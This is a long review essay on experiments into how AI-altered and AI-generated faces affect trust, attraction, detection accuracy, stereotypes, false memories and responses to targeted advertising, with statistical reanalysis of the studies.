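Almost all of this research took place in laboratories or used politicians. In *Can Digital Face-Morphs Influence Attitudes and Online Behaviors?*, Peer, Samat and Acquisti (2018) asked whether a company could use the method on ordinary customers, using pictures from their social media. They asked about 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for a link to their Facebook profile. Of these, 41% supplied one, and 20% had usable public pictures. The researchers again mixed faces in a 60:40 ratio.

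In the first experiment, 188 men imagined that they wanted to learn a musical instrument. Each saw two private teachers with similar experience and rates. One teacher's picture blended a stock photograph with the participant's own face (the self-morph), and the other's blended a stock photograph with a different participant's face. The self-morph got 49% of the choices. The men rated the two teachers about equally for trustworthiness, at 5.01 for the self-morph and 5.07 for the other. The largest difference in the self-morph's favour was in how knowledgeable the teacher seemed (4.55 against 4.32), but chance often produces differences that large.

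The second experiment tested whether 310 women would admit more readily to sensitive behaviour if the therapist looked a little like them. Women who saw a therapist's face blended with their own scored 2.91, and those who saw another blend scored 3.08. The difference was small, ran opposite to the expected direction and was consistent with chance. The two groups rated the therapist's trustworthiness almost identically.

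After two failures, Peer and colleagues used a design closer to the original studies. They took high-quality photographs of 495 men and women in a laboratory and asked them to rate the blended faces. Self-morphs averaged 4.59 for trustworthiness and other blends 4.46, a d of 0.11. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that if resemblance had no effect, about 23% of such experiments would still find a difference at least this large. The result was therefore not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 5%.

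All six individual ratings in this study slightly favoured the self-morphs. Liking came closest to a clear result, at 4.17 against 3.96 (d = 0.18, p = 0.05), but this is weak evidence. With six independent ratings and no true effects, the chance that at least one would reach the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Ratings of the same face are not independent, so the actual figure is probably lower, but one borderline result out of six is still unsurprising. The consistent direction of the six differences deserves some weight, because a weak general preference would produce it. A single chance difference could also produce it if people who like a face tend to rate it well on everything.

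### What a result of 0.11 rules out

With *n*₁ and *n*₂ people in the two groups, the 95% interval around a small d is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

If the 495 participants split evenly, the standard error is about 0.09 and the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.11 runs from about −0.07 to 0.29. The study is therefore strong evidence against a medium effect on trust (0.5) and against anything as large as Tanner and Maeng's 0.4 for Woods. It does not rule out a small effect (0.2) or no effect. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, a randomly chosen self-morph rating would be higher than a randomly chosen control rating about 58% of the time. If it were 0.11, this would happen about 53% of the time.

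To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of a given size at the usual 5% level, a study needs about this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from aiming for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For d = 0.11, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.0121, or about 1,300 people per group and 2,600 in total. Because the formula divides by d², halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

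| True effect (d) | Chance of detecting it with 495 people | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 175 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 390 |
| 0.11 | 23% | 1,300 |

The hiring choice is less informative. With only 188 men, the true share behind the 49% result could be anywhere from about 42% to 56%. The experiment could easily have missed an increase from 50% to 55% in a music teacher's chance of being hired, and a teacher would probably consider that gain worthwhile for altering a photograph.

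### Why the experiments disagree

Peer and colleagues suggest that their failure to replicate earlier findings may be due to the participants' gender, the quality of the images, the morphing procedure, the sample size or the choice of what to measure. There is more evidence about some of these explanations than others.

Gender seems unlikely to explain why the music-teacher experiment found no effect, since all its participants were men. *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females* found that men preferred self-resembling faces across several degrees of resemblance, while the same tendency in women was too weak to be significant.

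Poor pictures are a more plausible explanation. Facebook photographs vary in lighting, angle and expression, and a blend made from a bad one may retain little of the person's likeness. The laboratory study had good photographs and produced slightly more favourable results than the other two, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. An advertiser who depends on whatever pictures people have posted would still have to deal with poor quality.

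The blends may not have resembled the viewers enough. Participants in the laboratory study rated self-morphs as hardly more similar to themselves than other faces (3.51 against 3.41), but a lack of trust may partly explain the small difference, because Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) found that trusting a face makes people see more of themselves in it. Giang and colleagues tested the resemblance in a better way before running the money game. In a separate study, people judged participants and their self-morphs to be more closely related than real first-degree relatives, such as siblings. Participants also found it easier to recognise the self-morphs later as faces they had seen before. In that experiment, at least, the resemblance was strong enough to change how participants processed the faces, but it did not make them cooperate more.

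Differences in the task explain some of the conflict, but not the music teacher result. The effect on voters was strongest when they knew nothing about the candidates, and one might expect it to fade once people have real information. But the men choosing a music teacher had almost nothing to go on either, since the two teachers had similar experience and charged similar rates. They also saw the faces side by side, which should have made even a slight preference visible. These conditions are close to those in which a self-morph should work best.

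Sample size probably explains more than any of the other factors. In a small study, only a large observed difference can reach significance. If researchers split 73 people into two groups, the observed d must be about 0.47 or more. If the true effect is 0.11, most studies of that size will find no significant effect, and any that do will overstate it at least fourfold. If journals prefer to publish significant results, the published record will then show a strong effect that larger studies cannot reproduce. There is no proof that this happened with self-morphs, but the evidence is consistent with it. DeBruine's interval extends almost to zero, and the largest direct test of trust found a much smaller difference than the early studies would suggest.

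On this evidence, a self-morph's effect on trust is most likely small, and it may be zero. The strongest positive result for candidates deserves some weight because the study had a good control, but it comes from 73 people judging politicians they did not know. Peer and colleagues accurately report finding no evidence of more positive reactions in attitudes or behaviour, but their data do not rule out an effect.

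### Faces that resemble the viewer too much

In the more recent *Is Similarity in Advertising a Double-Edged Sword?*, Arno De Caigny and Gudrun Roose varied how much AI-generated faces resembled each consumer, using software to measure the resemblance. ARF's *Issue Summary* (2026) reports that across two studies, purchase intentions rose with similarity up to a point and then declined. Advertising performed best when faces were roughly 50–70% similar to the viewer, with an estimated optimum of about 57%. De Caigny and Roose call the decline beyond the optimum a "too-similar-to-me" effect. Possible causes are discomfort, a feeling of intrusion, and greater awareness that someone is trying to persuade.

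The 57% optimum is a similarity score, not the proportion of the viewer's face to use in the blend. Someone who already looks much like the model will score high against a blend containing very little of their own face, while the same blending weight might produce a low score for someone who looks quite different. The score also depends on the software, and another program could put the same pair of faces at 40% or 75%. Matching the viewer's age, sex and ethnicity can raise the score too. ARF's *Inside the Journal of Advertising Research* describes the optimum as a "concrete guardrail" for practitioners. The existence of a decline seems a more useful finding than the exact point where it starts, because locating the top of a shallow curve usually takes far more data than showing that the curve bends.

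The decline is consistent with the backlash Bailenson reported, but the two may have different causes. A viewer may recognise her own face and object to its use, or she may feel uneasy about a face that resembles hers without knowing why. An advertiser might reduce the first reaction by asking permission, but that would do little about the second.

Two of the older experiments, the Florida experiment and the one by Giang and colleagues, both gave the participant's face a weight of 40% but reached opposite results, so a curve of this kind does not easily reconcile them. The curve also describes what people say they would buy, which may differ from what they do buy.

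Peer and colleagues leave open whether companies, with more resources and stronger incentives, could succeed where they did not. Companies can certainly gather data more easily. If a self-morph raised an advertisement's click-through rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, the gain would be too small for any of these experiments to detect. A platform would have an 80% chance of detecting it after showing each version about 163,000 times, a modest number for a national campaign.

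## Experiments on how altered and invented faces change judgements of a person

A self-morph is made for one viewer, but other changes to a face could influence almost everybody. Software can smooth someone's skin, widen their smile during a call, or put an invented person in their place. Experiments on these changes have mostly found larger effects than the recent self-morph studies did.

### Beauty filters

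The halo effect is hard to isolate with ordinary photographs, because the attractive and unattractive faces belong to different people, who may differ in other ways. A beauty filter avoids this by producing a more attractive version of the same person. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a filter from a selfie app with over 500 million downloads to photographs of 462 people. The people varied in age, sex and ethnicity, and all had neutral expressions. The 2,748 participants, most of them white and living in Britain or the United States, each rated their first impressions of ten faces on seven-point scales. Five of the faces were filtered, but participants did not know this, and nobody saw the same person both with and without the filter.

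Filtering raised average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01. Attractiveness rose for 96% of the people pictured and fell for none, and the least attractive gained the most. The same people also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy when filtered. The size of these gains can be calculated from the straight lines that Gulati and colleagues fitted to their data, because such lines pass through the averages. For trustworthiness, the unfiltered average is 3.34 + 0.20 × 3.57 = 4.05, and the filtered average is 3.50 + 0.17 × 5.01 = 4.35. The slopes (0.20 and 0.17) are the increases in trustworthiness associated with each extra point of attractiveness.

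| Trait | Average, unfiltered | Average, filtered | Slope, unfiltered | Slope, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Sociability | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Happiness | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Making a face more attractive raises trust by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.13 for faces blended with the viewer's own in Peer and colleagues' laboratory study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different faces and methods, but an advertiser who wants a trustworthy face would probably do better to make it attractive than to make it resemble the viewer.

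The slopes also show that the halo was weaker among filtered faces, most of all for intelligence. Attractiveness accounted for 33% of the variation in intelligence ratings before filtering and only 4% afterwards. This drop was partly because the filter made people more alike in attractiveness, but if the slope had stayed at 0.30, that change would have reduced the 33% only to about 26%. Gulati and colleagues think that beyond a certain level, extra attractiveness does little to raise other ratings.

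They suggest that filters could therefore reduce the bias. This might be true if everyone used one. Where only some people do, the average ratings matter more than the slopes, and users gain an unearned advantage over everyone else in how intelligent and honest they seem.

Women benefited less than men from the filter. Participants rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, and the gap in intelligence widened after filtering. Gulati and colleagues also report that men rated filtered women as less intelligent, on average, than unfiltered women. The evidence for this fall is weaker than for the widening gap, because the researchers rescaled the ratings separately for filtered and unfiltered faces to compare male and female raters, and they warn against pairwise comparisons between the two sets. They suggest that a different stereotype may apply to very attractive women, but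 they did not test this. They also did not ask about vanity or other unflattering traits that earlier studies have linked to good looks, so the filter may have drawbacks that these ratings do not measure.

### Smiles altered during a live conversation

Changing one person's face in a conversation can affect how both people behave. For *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (2024), Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues built a video-call system that alters each person's face before the other sees it. It adds or removes a fixed amount of smile, whether the person is talking, listening or already smiling.

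Thirty-one single heterosexual people, aged 20 to 27, each had four-minute video dates with up to four partners, for a total of 60 dates. In matched dates, the software increased both people's smiles or decreased both. In mismatched dates, it increased one and decreased the other. Participants saw their partner's altered face but not their own. They gave ratings before each date, based on a photograph of the partner, and again afterwards.

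When the software increased a partner's smile, participants thought that the partner liked them more. They most wanted to see the partner again when both smiles had been increased, and this wish was stronger than in mismatched dates (Cohen's d > 0.55). They also rated the conversation as better in matched dates. Even dates in which both smiles had been reduced scored higher than mismatched ones, although the researchers had predicted that two enhanced smiles would do best.

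Participants did not rate partners with increased smiles as smiling significantly more, nor did they copy the artificial smiles. The two people's expressions were most closely synchronised when the software had reduced both smiles. These findings make the result for attraction harder to explain. Participants could not see how the software changed their own faces, so that change could influence them only through their partner's behaviour. The partner's voice may have been one such influence. Men's vocal resonances shifted upwards when they spoke to women with increased smiles, but women's voices showed no such change.

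With so few people, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Arias-Sarah and colleagues planned for 33 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. But they compared pairs of conditions at a stricter 0.8% level to allow for the number of comparisons. At that level, 31 people give only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and an observed difference must reach about 0.51 to be significant. The reported effects are just above this threshold, so they are probably larger than the true ones. The overall interaction between the two people's smiles is stronger evidence (p = 0.001), though it is still based on about 15 dates of each kind.

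The experiment also included no dates with unaltered faces, so it cannot show whether two enhanced smiles made a call better than an ordinary one or mismatched smiles made it worse. A dating app considering the technique would need to know this, as would a person thinking of secretly enhancing their own smile.

Nobody appeared to notice the alteration, even though the debriefing questions became more and more specific. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call for public discussion of how to regulate such filters. They describe their set-up, in which a third party secretly controls how two people see each other, as the most dystopian use of the technology.

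### Telling invented faces from photographs

Research from a few years ago suggested that people could not tell invented faces from real ones. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) tested faces from StyleGAN2. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 315 people sorted them from real photographs with 48.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A year later, *AI Hyperrealism*, by Miller, Steward and colleagues, reported that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than real faces. Those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. Image generators of that period had learned mainly from pictures of white people, which may explain why their white faces were the most convincing.

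More recent studies disagree widely, and they also used different kinds of faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues used StyleGAN3, a later system of the same type (*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, 2025). Kramer, Jones and colleagues had ChatGPT invent a new person to match each of 96 photographs (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, 2025). A team led by Alexis McGuire mixed older generated faces with ones from a diffusion model (described in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*). Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues used faces from the diffusion model Adobe Firefly and showed each for less than three seconds (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 2026). Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico took their generated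 faces from a commercial website, removed the colour and cropped out the hair (*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, 2026).

Two larger studies found much better performance. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements of pictures, including portraits, full figures and groups. The accuracy figures for that study in the table below come from *What you see is not what you get anymore*. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested portraits that ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025.

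| Study | Source of the invented images | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3, each beside a real face | 119 | 42% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | 110 | 43% |
| Lancaster University | An older generator and a diffusion model | 169 | 58% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Commercial website | 54 | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Several diffusion models from 2024 | 50,444 | 76% of fakes, 74% of photographs |
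| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% |

The contrast between the two ChatGPT studies is the most puzzling, because both used the same version of the chatbot and took their real photographs from the same collection. Kramer and colleagues' participants spotted only about one invented face in five. One difference is that these researchers edited every invented picture by hand to match the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of the corresponding photograph. Kim and Kim's participants said they relied mainly on texture, a painting-like appearance and intuition, and among phone users each of these was associated with higher accuracy. The editing may have removed some of the cues that made those methods work.

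Practice may matter too. Kim and Kim's participants first judged four faces and learned the right answers, which could have taught them what ChatGPT's portraits look like. Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback. To check that people were paying attention, they inserted a few grossly distorted faces, which might have led some participants to conclude that fakes look obviously wrong.

An impostor can edit a picture and discard the unconvincing attempts, and Kamali and colleagues found that such human selection affects how often people are fooled. The 43% figure may therefore better reflect a careful impostor's pictures, and the 85% figure what a chatbot produces without further work. Accuracy also fell with age in Kim and Kim's data, from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties, and the decline was steeper on phones than on computers.

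Kramer and colleagues then tested deepfakes of celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. Participants recognised 32% of the fakes. When they knew an actor's face well, they were more likely to accept genuine photographs, but also slightly more likely to accept fakes. Another group, who saw two genuine photographs beside each picture, recognised 56% of the fakes, but acceptance of genuine photographs fell from 70% to 62%.

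### Why people trust invented faces more

Nightingale and Farid also had 223 people rate faces for trustworthiness, and Sulimani and colleagues report that the invented faces scored 7.7% higher than real ones. McGuire's team has since found a larger gap with newer diffusion software. On a seven-point scale, real faces averaged 4.03, faces from the older generator 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70. The diffusion faces were the most trusted even though people had found them less realistic than those from the older generator.

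One group judged whether the faces were real, and a different group rated their trustworthiness. The experiment therefore does not show how any individual combined the two judgements, or that people trust a face they know to be artificial. McGuire suggests that realism and trustworthiness may depend on separate psychological mechanisms.

Attractiveness could explain part of the gap in trust. In Sulimani and colleagues' study, AI-generated faces averaged 4.58 for attractiveness and real ones 3.55. If each extra point of attractiveness adds 0.20 points of trust, as among the unfiltered faces in the beauty-filter study, this difference would add about 0.2 points, which is more than half of the older generator's advantage but less than a third of the diffusion model's. The estimate is generous, because the study's real faces came from a research database of plain, standardised photographs, which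 may be less flattering than the pictures people post of themselves.

Another popular explanation is that generators produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar and therefore safe. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this by measuring how far each of 1,200 faces lay from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. Generated faces were more average, but averageness had no detectable effect on how often people classified a face correctly. People trusted more average faces more in only 10 of the 24 combinations of sex, ethnicity and image source, and trusted them less in one. Averageness may therefore contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ivory and Nightingale did not measure how happy each face looked, and a generator whose faces smile more often than those in ordinary photographs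 would gain trust for that reason alone.

### Training people to spot fakes

Gray and colleagues devised a five-minute lesson that pointed out typical faults in synthetic faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and face, and then gave feedback on ten practice faces. They tested it on ordinary viewers and on super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Without the lesson, ordinary viewers identified 31% of StyleGAN3 faces as fake and super-recognisers 41%. In separate groups who took the lesson, ordinary viewers identified 51% and super-recognisers 64%.

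These gains look impressive, but a viewer can catch more fakes just by calling more faces fake. Researchers therefore calculate two quantities. Sensitivity (*d*′, which is unrelated to Cohen's *d*) measures how well someone separates fakes from photographs, with zero meaning no better than guessing. The criterion (*c*) measures how reluctant they are to answer "fake". Together they give the share of real faces that a viewer wrongly calls fake:

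false alarms = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. For untrained ordinary viewers, *d*′ averaged −0.49 and *c* 0.34, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 46%. For trained ones, both were close to zero, which gives about 51%. These rates are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. After training, ordinary viewers performed at about chance rather than below it, and doubted real faces about as often as fake ones. Super-recognisers improved more convincingly, catching many more fakes while their false alarms stayed near 37%.

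In a second version of the test, participants see a real and an invented face side by side and choose which is fake, so they can't score better just by being more suspicious. Accuracy was 42% for untrained ordinary viewers and 48% for trained ones, compared with 54% for untrained super-recognisers and 64% for trained ones. The lesson seems to improve perception, but it relies on visible faults, so it would presumably help less with generators that make fewer of them.

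### Whether suspicion spreads to real faces

McGuire warns that convincing fakes could erode trust throughout society. There is much more evidence that people misclassify real faces than that they already trust them less.

Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, came closest to testing the idea directly. They showed 30 people photographs of real faces and described some of them as fake. When participants believed that a smiling face was fake, they rated its expression as less positive and took longer to evaluate it. Angry faces were unaffected, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). However, participants received a label for each picture, so the study did not test the effect of knowing in general that fakes exist. They also rated the faces' expressions rather than how much they trusted them.

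Sulimani and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people conform more to faces they believe are real, whether or not they are right. If so, a real person mistaken for a fake would lose some influence.

General awareness of artificial faces has not made people suspicious of every face. Ivory and colleagues told participants that they would see both real and artificial faces, but participants still tended to answer "real". They argue that this tendency is probably stronger in daily life, where people are not warned beforehand. Sulimani and colleagues, however, found no bias towards either answer.

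When fakes are rare, even viewers who don't lean towards judging faces real or fake will doubt many real people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the earlier portrait study caught 84.7% of the invented faces and wrongly doubted 14.3% of the real ones. If someone with these error rates looked at 1,000 profile pictures, 50 of them invented, she would catch about 42 fakes and doubt about 136 real people, so about three-quarters of her suspicions would be wrong. In practice she might well be less suspicious than in a test where half the faces are fake, but then she would also miss more fakes.

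Software can make the same kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues gave the test to 19 AI models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every invented face in the main test but also rejected 23% of the real photographs. A dating site that used this model to screen profiles would turn away many genuine members.

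### First impressions and lasting relationships

Nearly all of these ratings come from people who looked at a still picture of a stranger, so they are relevant to decisions about who gets a chance. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants whose faces she rates at least 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and that her ratings have an average of 4.05 and a standard deviation of 1. About 17% of applicants pass. If the average rises by 0.3, as it did with the beauty filter, about 26% pass. The standard deviation is invented and few employers would use such a crude rule, but a small change in first impressions can have a large effect wherever people choose quickly from many candidates.

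Gulati and colleagues did not study how well a filter's advantage lasts after the selection, as people learn more about someone and revise their opinions. If two people meet in person, each sees the other's unaltered face, and the difference may count against the one who used a filter. If they only interact on screen, they might never see that difference.

The dating experiment came closer to real life, since participants had unscripted conversations and knew that they might be able to contact their partners afterwards. But they rated their partners immediately after each four-minute date, so the ratings do not show whether any couple met again or whether attraction lasted after participants learned that software had altered both smiles. To find out, researchers would have to follow pairs for months and tell some about the alteration earlier than others.

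## Experiments on beliefs about groups, memories and oneself

A picture can also change what viewers believe about people who do not appear in it, about the past, or about themselves. Most experiments on these effects showed all participants the same pictures. The results give a fair idea of what images can do, but applying them to personalised advertising requires an extra assumption, which differs between experiments.

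### Generated images and stereotypes

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers. 85% of the images showed white men, although men of all ethnic groups hold only about 44% of these jobs in the United States. The researchers then tested whether seeing the images would change who people think does this work.

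In each of 100 trials, 100 participants saw photographs of six real people of similar age and attractiveness (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black) and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half the participants then looked at 100 sets of three generated images of managers, each set for 1.5 seconds, while the other half looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

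Participants who saw the generated managers chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. In the other group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46, 95% interval 1 to 13 points). The share for Asian women fell the most, from 20.2% to 17.1%, while the share for white women barely changed. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

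Two and a half minutes of pictures were therefore enough to shift people's choices, but their beliefs may have shifted less. Someone who thinks white men are only slightly more likely than others to be financial managers could reasonably click on the white man every time, so the percentages are not participants' estimates of how many managers are white men. Participants who saw the pictures also knew they showed AI-generated financial managers, and some may have guessed why the same question came up again. The other group saw abstract patterns and would have had no such hint.

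The second test came straight after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to find out how long such effects last. Another of their experiments suggests that repetition strengthens them. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each answer they saw the answer of an AI system that chose "sad" too often. The share of "sad" among their own first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61% in the last. The rise was smaller when the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's. Advertisements are also repeated, but they don't usually correct the viewer after each judgement.

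The pictures of financial managers came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now old. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reviews studies that found related biases in other generators. In 15,000 pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 2, for example, women in female-dominated jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men did. These generators are old as well, and an advertiser can override a generator's defaults by specifying the sex and ethnicity of the person in each picture.

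The experiment suggests that a lopsided run of pictures can change viewers' judgements of a group, at least briefly. Personalisation could create a lopsided run for each viewer even if the campaign as a whole is balanced. Suppose a bank shows every customer an adviser of the customer's own sex and ethnicity. The advisers might match the population overall, but each customer would see only one kind. If the effect carries over, customers' beliefs would shift in different directions, with each customer becoming more inclined to think that financial advisers are people like them. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment saw pictures matched to themselves.

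*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports an experiment on standards of beauty. Participants first rated the same four real candidates. They then saw profiles with ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or eight AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive (5.75 out of 7 on average). People who had seen the generated faces then rated identical real candidates lower than did people who had seen ordinary photographs. Adding a generated face to a profile had mixed effects on how people judged that profile.

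The beauty-filter experiment suggested that people who use filters gain an advantage over those who don't. In this experiment, generated faces put real people at a disadvantage. Very attractive photographs of real people might well have the same effect, since the researchers chose the generated faces for their looks. The faces were not personalised. Where tastes differ, a system that learned which faces each viewer found most attractive could in principle strengthen the contrast.

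### Edited pictures and false memories

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-edited pictures could distort people's memory of the originals. Two hundred people in the United States spent two minutes looking at 24 photographs, which included travel pictures, news pictures and a wedding. They played Pac-Man for two minutes and then, in four groups of 50, saw a second set of pictures. The first group saw the original photographs again. The second saw the same set, but with 12 of the photographs changed using Photoshop's AI tools, for example by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The third saw five-second AI-generated videos based on the original set, and the fourth saw videos based on the edited set. Finally, participants answered questions about the photographs they had seen first, such as whether the bride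 had been smiling.

The table covers the 12 photographs that had edited versions. Participants could also answer "unsure", so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Second set | False answers | Correct answers | Confidence in false answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 19% | 66% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 24% | 58% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31% | 54% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 39% | 44% | 5.4 |

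Participants gave about 1.5 more false answers out of 12 after seeing edited photographs than after seeing the originals again, and about 2.4 more after seeing videos made from the edited photographs. Based on the study's standard deviations, these effects are roughly d = 0.8 and d = 1.2, both large. Turning the edited photographs into videos clearly reduced the number of correct answers, but the evidence that it increased false ones is weaker.

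Changes to people misled participants most often. When an edit changed a person's expression, sex or ethnicity, 42% of answers were false, compared with 19% among participants who saw the original photographs twice. The figures for changes to objects were 21% and 16%. Each kind of edit appeared in only a few pictures, so the comparison between them is rough.

These errors were mild compared with remembering something that never happened. Participants saw each photograph for about five seconds, and the pictures showed strangers' lives. Someone who recalled a smiling bride may have remembered a picture they had seen but forgotten which set it came from. Still, the edits misled participants despite the general warning that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions. Participants were also more confident in their false answers after watching videos of edited photographs, which would matter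 if they were witnesses.

Earlier researchers tried to plant false memories of people's own lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant saw a faked photograph of themselves as a child in a hot-air balloon and did guided-imagery exercises over three interviews. Half of the participants came to remember the invented balloon ride, fully or in part. The photographs were highly personalised, but the experiment had only 20 participants, and the interviews also contributed a lot to the effect.

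Other studies suggest how much that help could matter. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which researchers asked students about a time they had supposedly spilt a punch bowl at a wedding. Of those who only thought about the event, 12% reported some false recollection, compared with 36% of those who deliberately imagined it. In a related experiment in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, none of 51 students recalled an invented event at the first interview, but 18% did at the second and 25% at the third. Advertisers can show a picture repeatedly, but they have no interviewer to encourage people to keep trying to remember.

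The reported rate of false memories also depends on how researchers count them. In that second experiment, 12% of the students had a full false memory by the systematic review's classification, while about twice as many had at least some false recollection. Researchers writing in Scientific American question how reliable experimenters' judgements are and whether the participants would agree that they remembered the event.

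Advertisements have distorted memories without any faked photograph of the viewer. In *Make My Memory* (2002), an advertisement made people more confident that they had shaken hands with Mickey Mouse as children. Some of them probably had, and the advertisement may just have reminded them. University of Washington's *I tawt I taw a bunny wabbit at Disneyland* (2001) describes a study by Elizabeth Loftus, Kathryn Braun and Rhiannon Ellis that avoided this problem by using Bugs Bunny, whom nobody could have met at Disneyland because he belongs to Disney's rival Warner Bros. After seeing a Disneyland advertisement that featured him, 16% of people thought they had met him there.

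The Disney advertisements referred to viewers' childhoods but were not personalised. Putting the viewer's own face next to the rabbit might be more convincing, since people who watch a virtual double of themselves do something can come to believe that they did it. However, the doubles in these experiments looked rather like cartoons.

An advertiser may be able to create false memories without a picture. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 papers on the effects of deepfakes and found two that measured false memories, both of which found deepfakes no more effective than text. In one of these, *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people deepfakes of film remakes that never existed, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. On average, 49% falsely remembered a given remake, and many remembered it as better than the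 original, but a short written description was just as effective. Ching and colleagues also cite experiments in which doctored photographs did no better than simple stories, possibly because people think harder about what they read.

This weakens the case that image editing poses a new danger to memory. The experiment on AI-edited pictures had no group that only read about the changes, so it cannot show whether a sentence about a smiling bride would have misled people just as well. On present evidence, a personalised picture could distort a viewer's memory, but there is little reason to think it would do so better than a well-written line of text.

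That could change with longer experiments. None of the 22 papers tested people again later, and Ching and colleagues point out that some messages become more persuasive with time because people remember the content but forget why they doubted it. Someone who dismisses a fake holiday picture of herself today might be less sure about it in five years.

### Advertisements as labels for the viewer

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed that people who know an advertiser chose them because of their online behaviour treat the advertisement as a social label, that is, as information about themselves. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, they compare this to a classic finding that donors gave again more readily after someone called them charitable.

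To test the idea, the researchers had 188 students browse the internet for ten minutes, then showed them all the same advertisement for a fictitious restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that the advertiser had chosen them because of their browsing, told others that it was because of characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. PsyPost's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the advertisement implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students in the age and gender group were no more likely to say they would buy the coupon than those given no explanation.

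In another experiment, people who believed they had been shown an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product because of their behaviour saw themselves as more environmentally conscious, and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause afterwards. The donation is useful evidence because it did not involve the advertised product. But advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people saw themselves if they had no interest in outdoor activities.

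The students differed only in what they believed about why they were seeing the restaurant advertisement, which was not itself personalised. The result therefore supports a claim about known targeting and suggests that secretly tailoring a picture would not have this effect. A label's effect depends on the viewer knowing about the tailoring, unlike that of a self-morph, which depends on her not noticing it. Few people would learn that an advertisement is targeted from the small blue "AdChoices" icon that marks many such advertisements, since surveys suggest that most don't know what it means.

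The findings also complicate the idea that people resist a tactic once they recognise it, because these students knew about the targeting and became more willing to buy, perhaps because the label was flattering. A picture could imply something less welcome. A woman who learns that an advertiser used her browsing to choose a tired face to show her next to a jar of eye cream may feel older, or she may resent the advertiser. Summers and colleagues' results suggest that matching a model to the viewer's age and sex would have little effect of this kind, because students who thought the advertiser had used those characteristics behaved like those who knew nothing about targeting.

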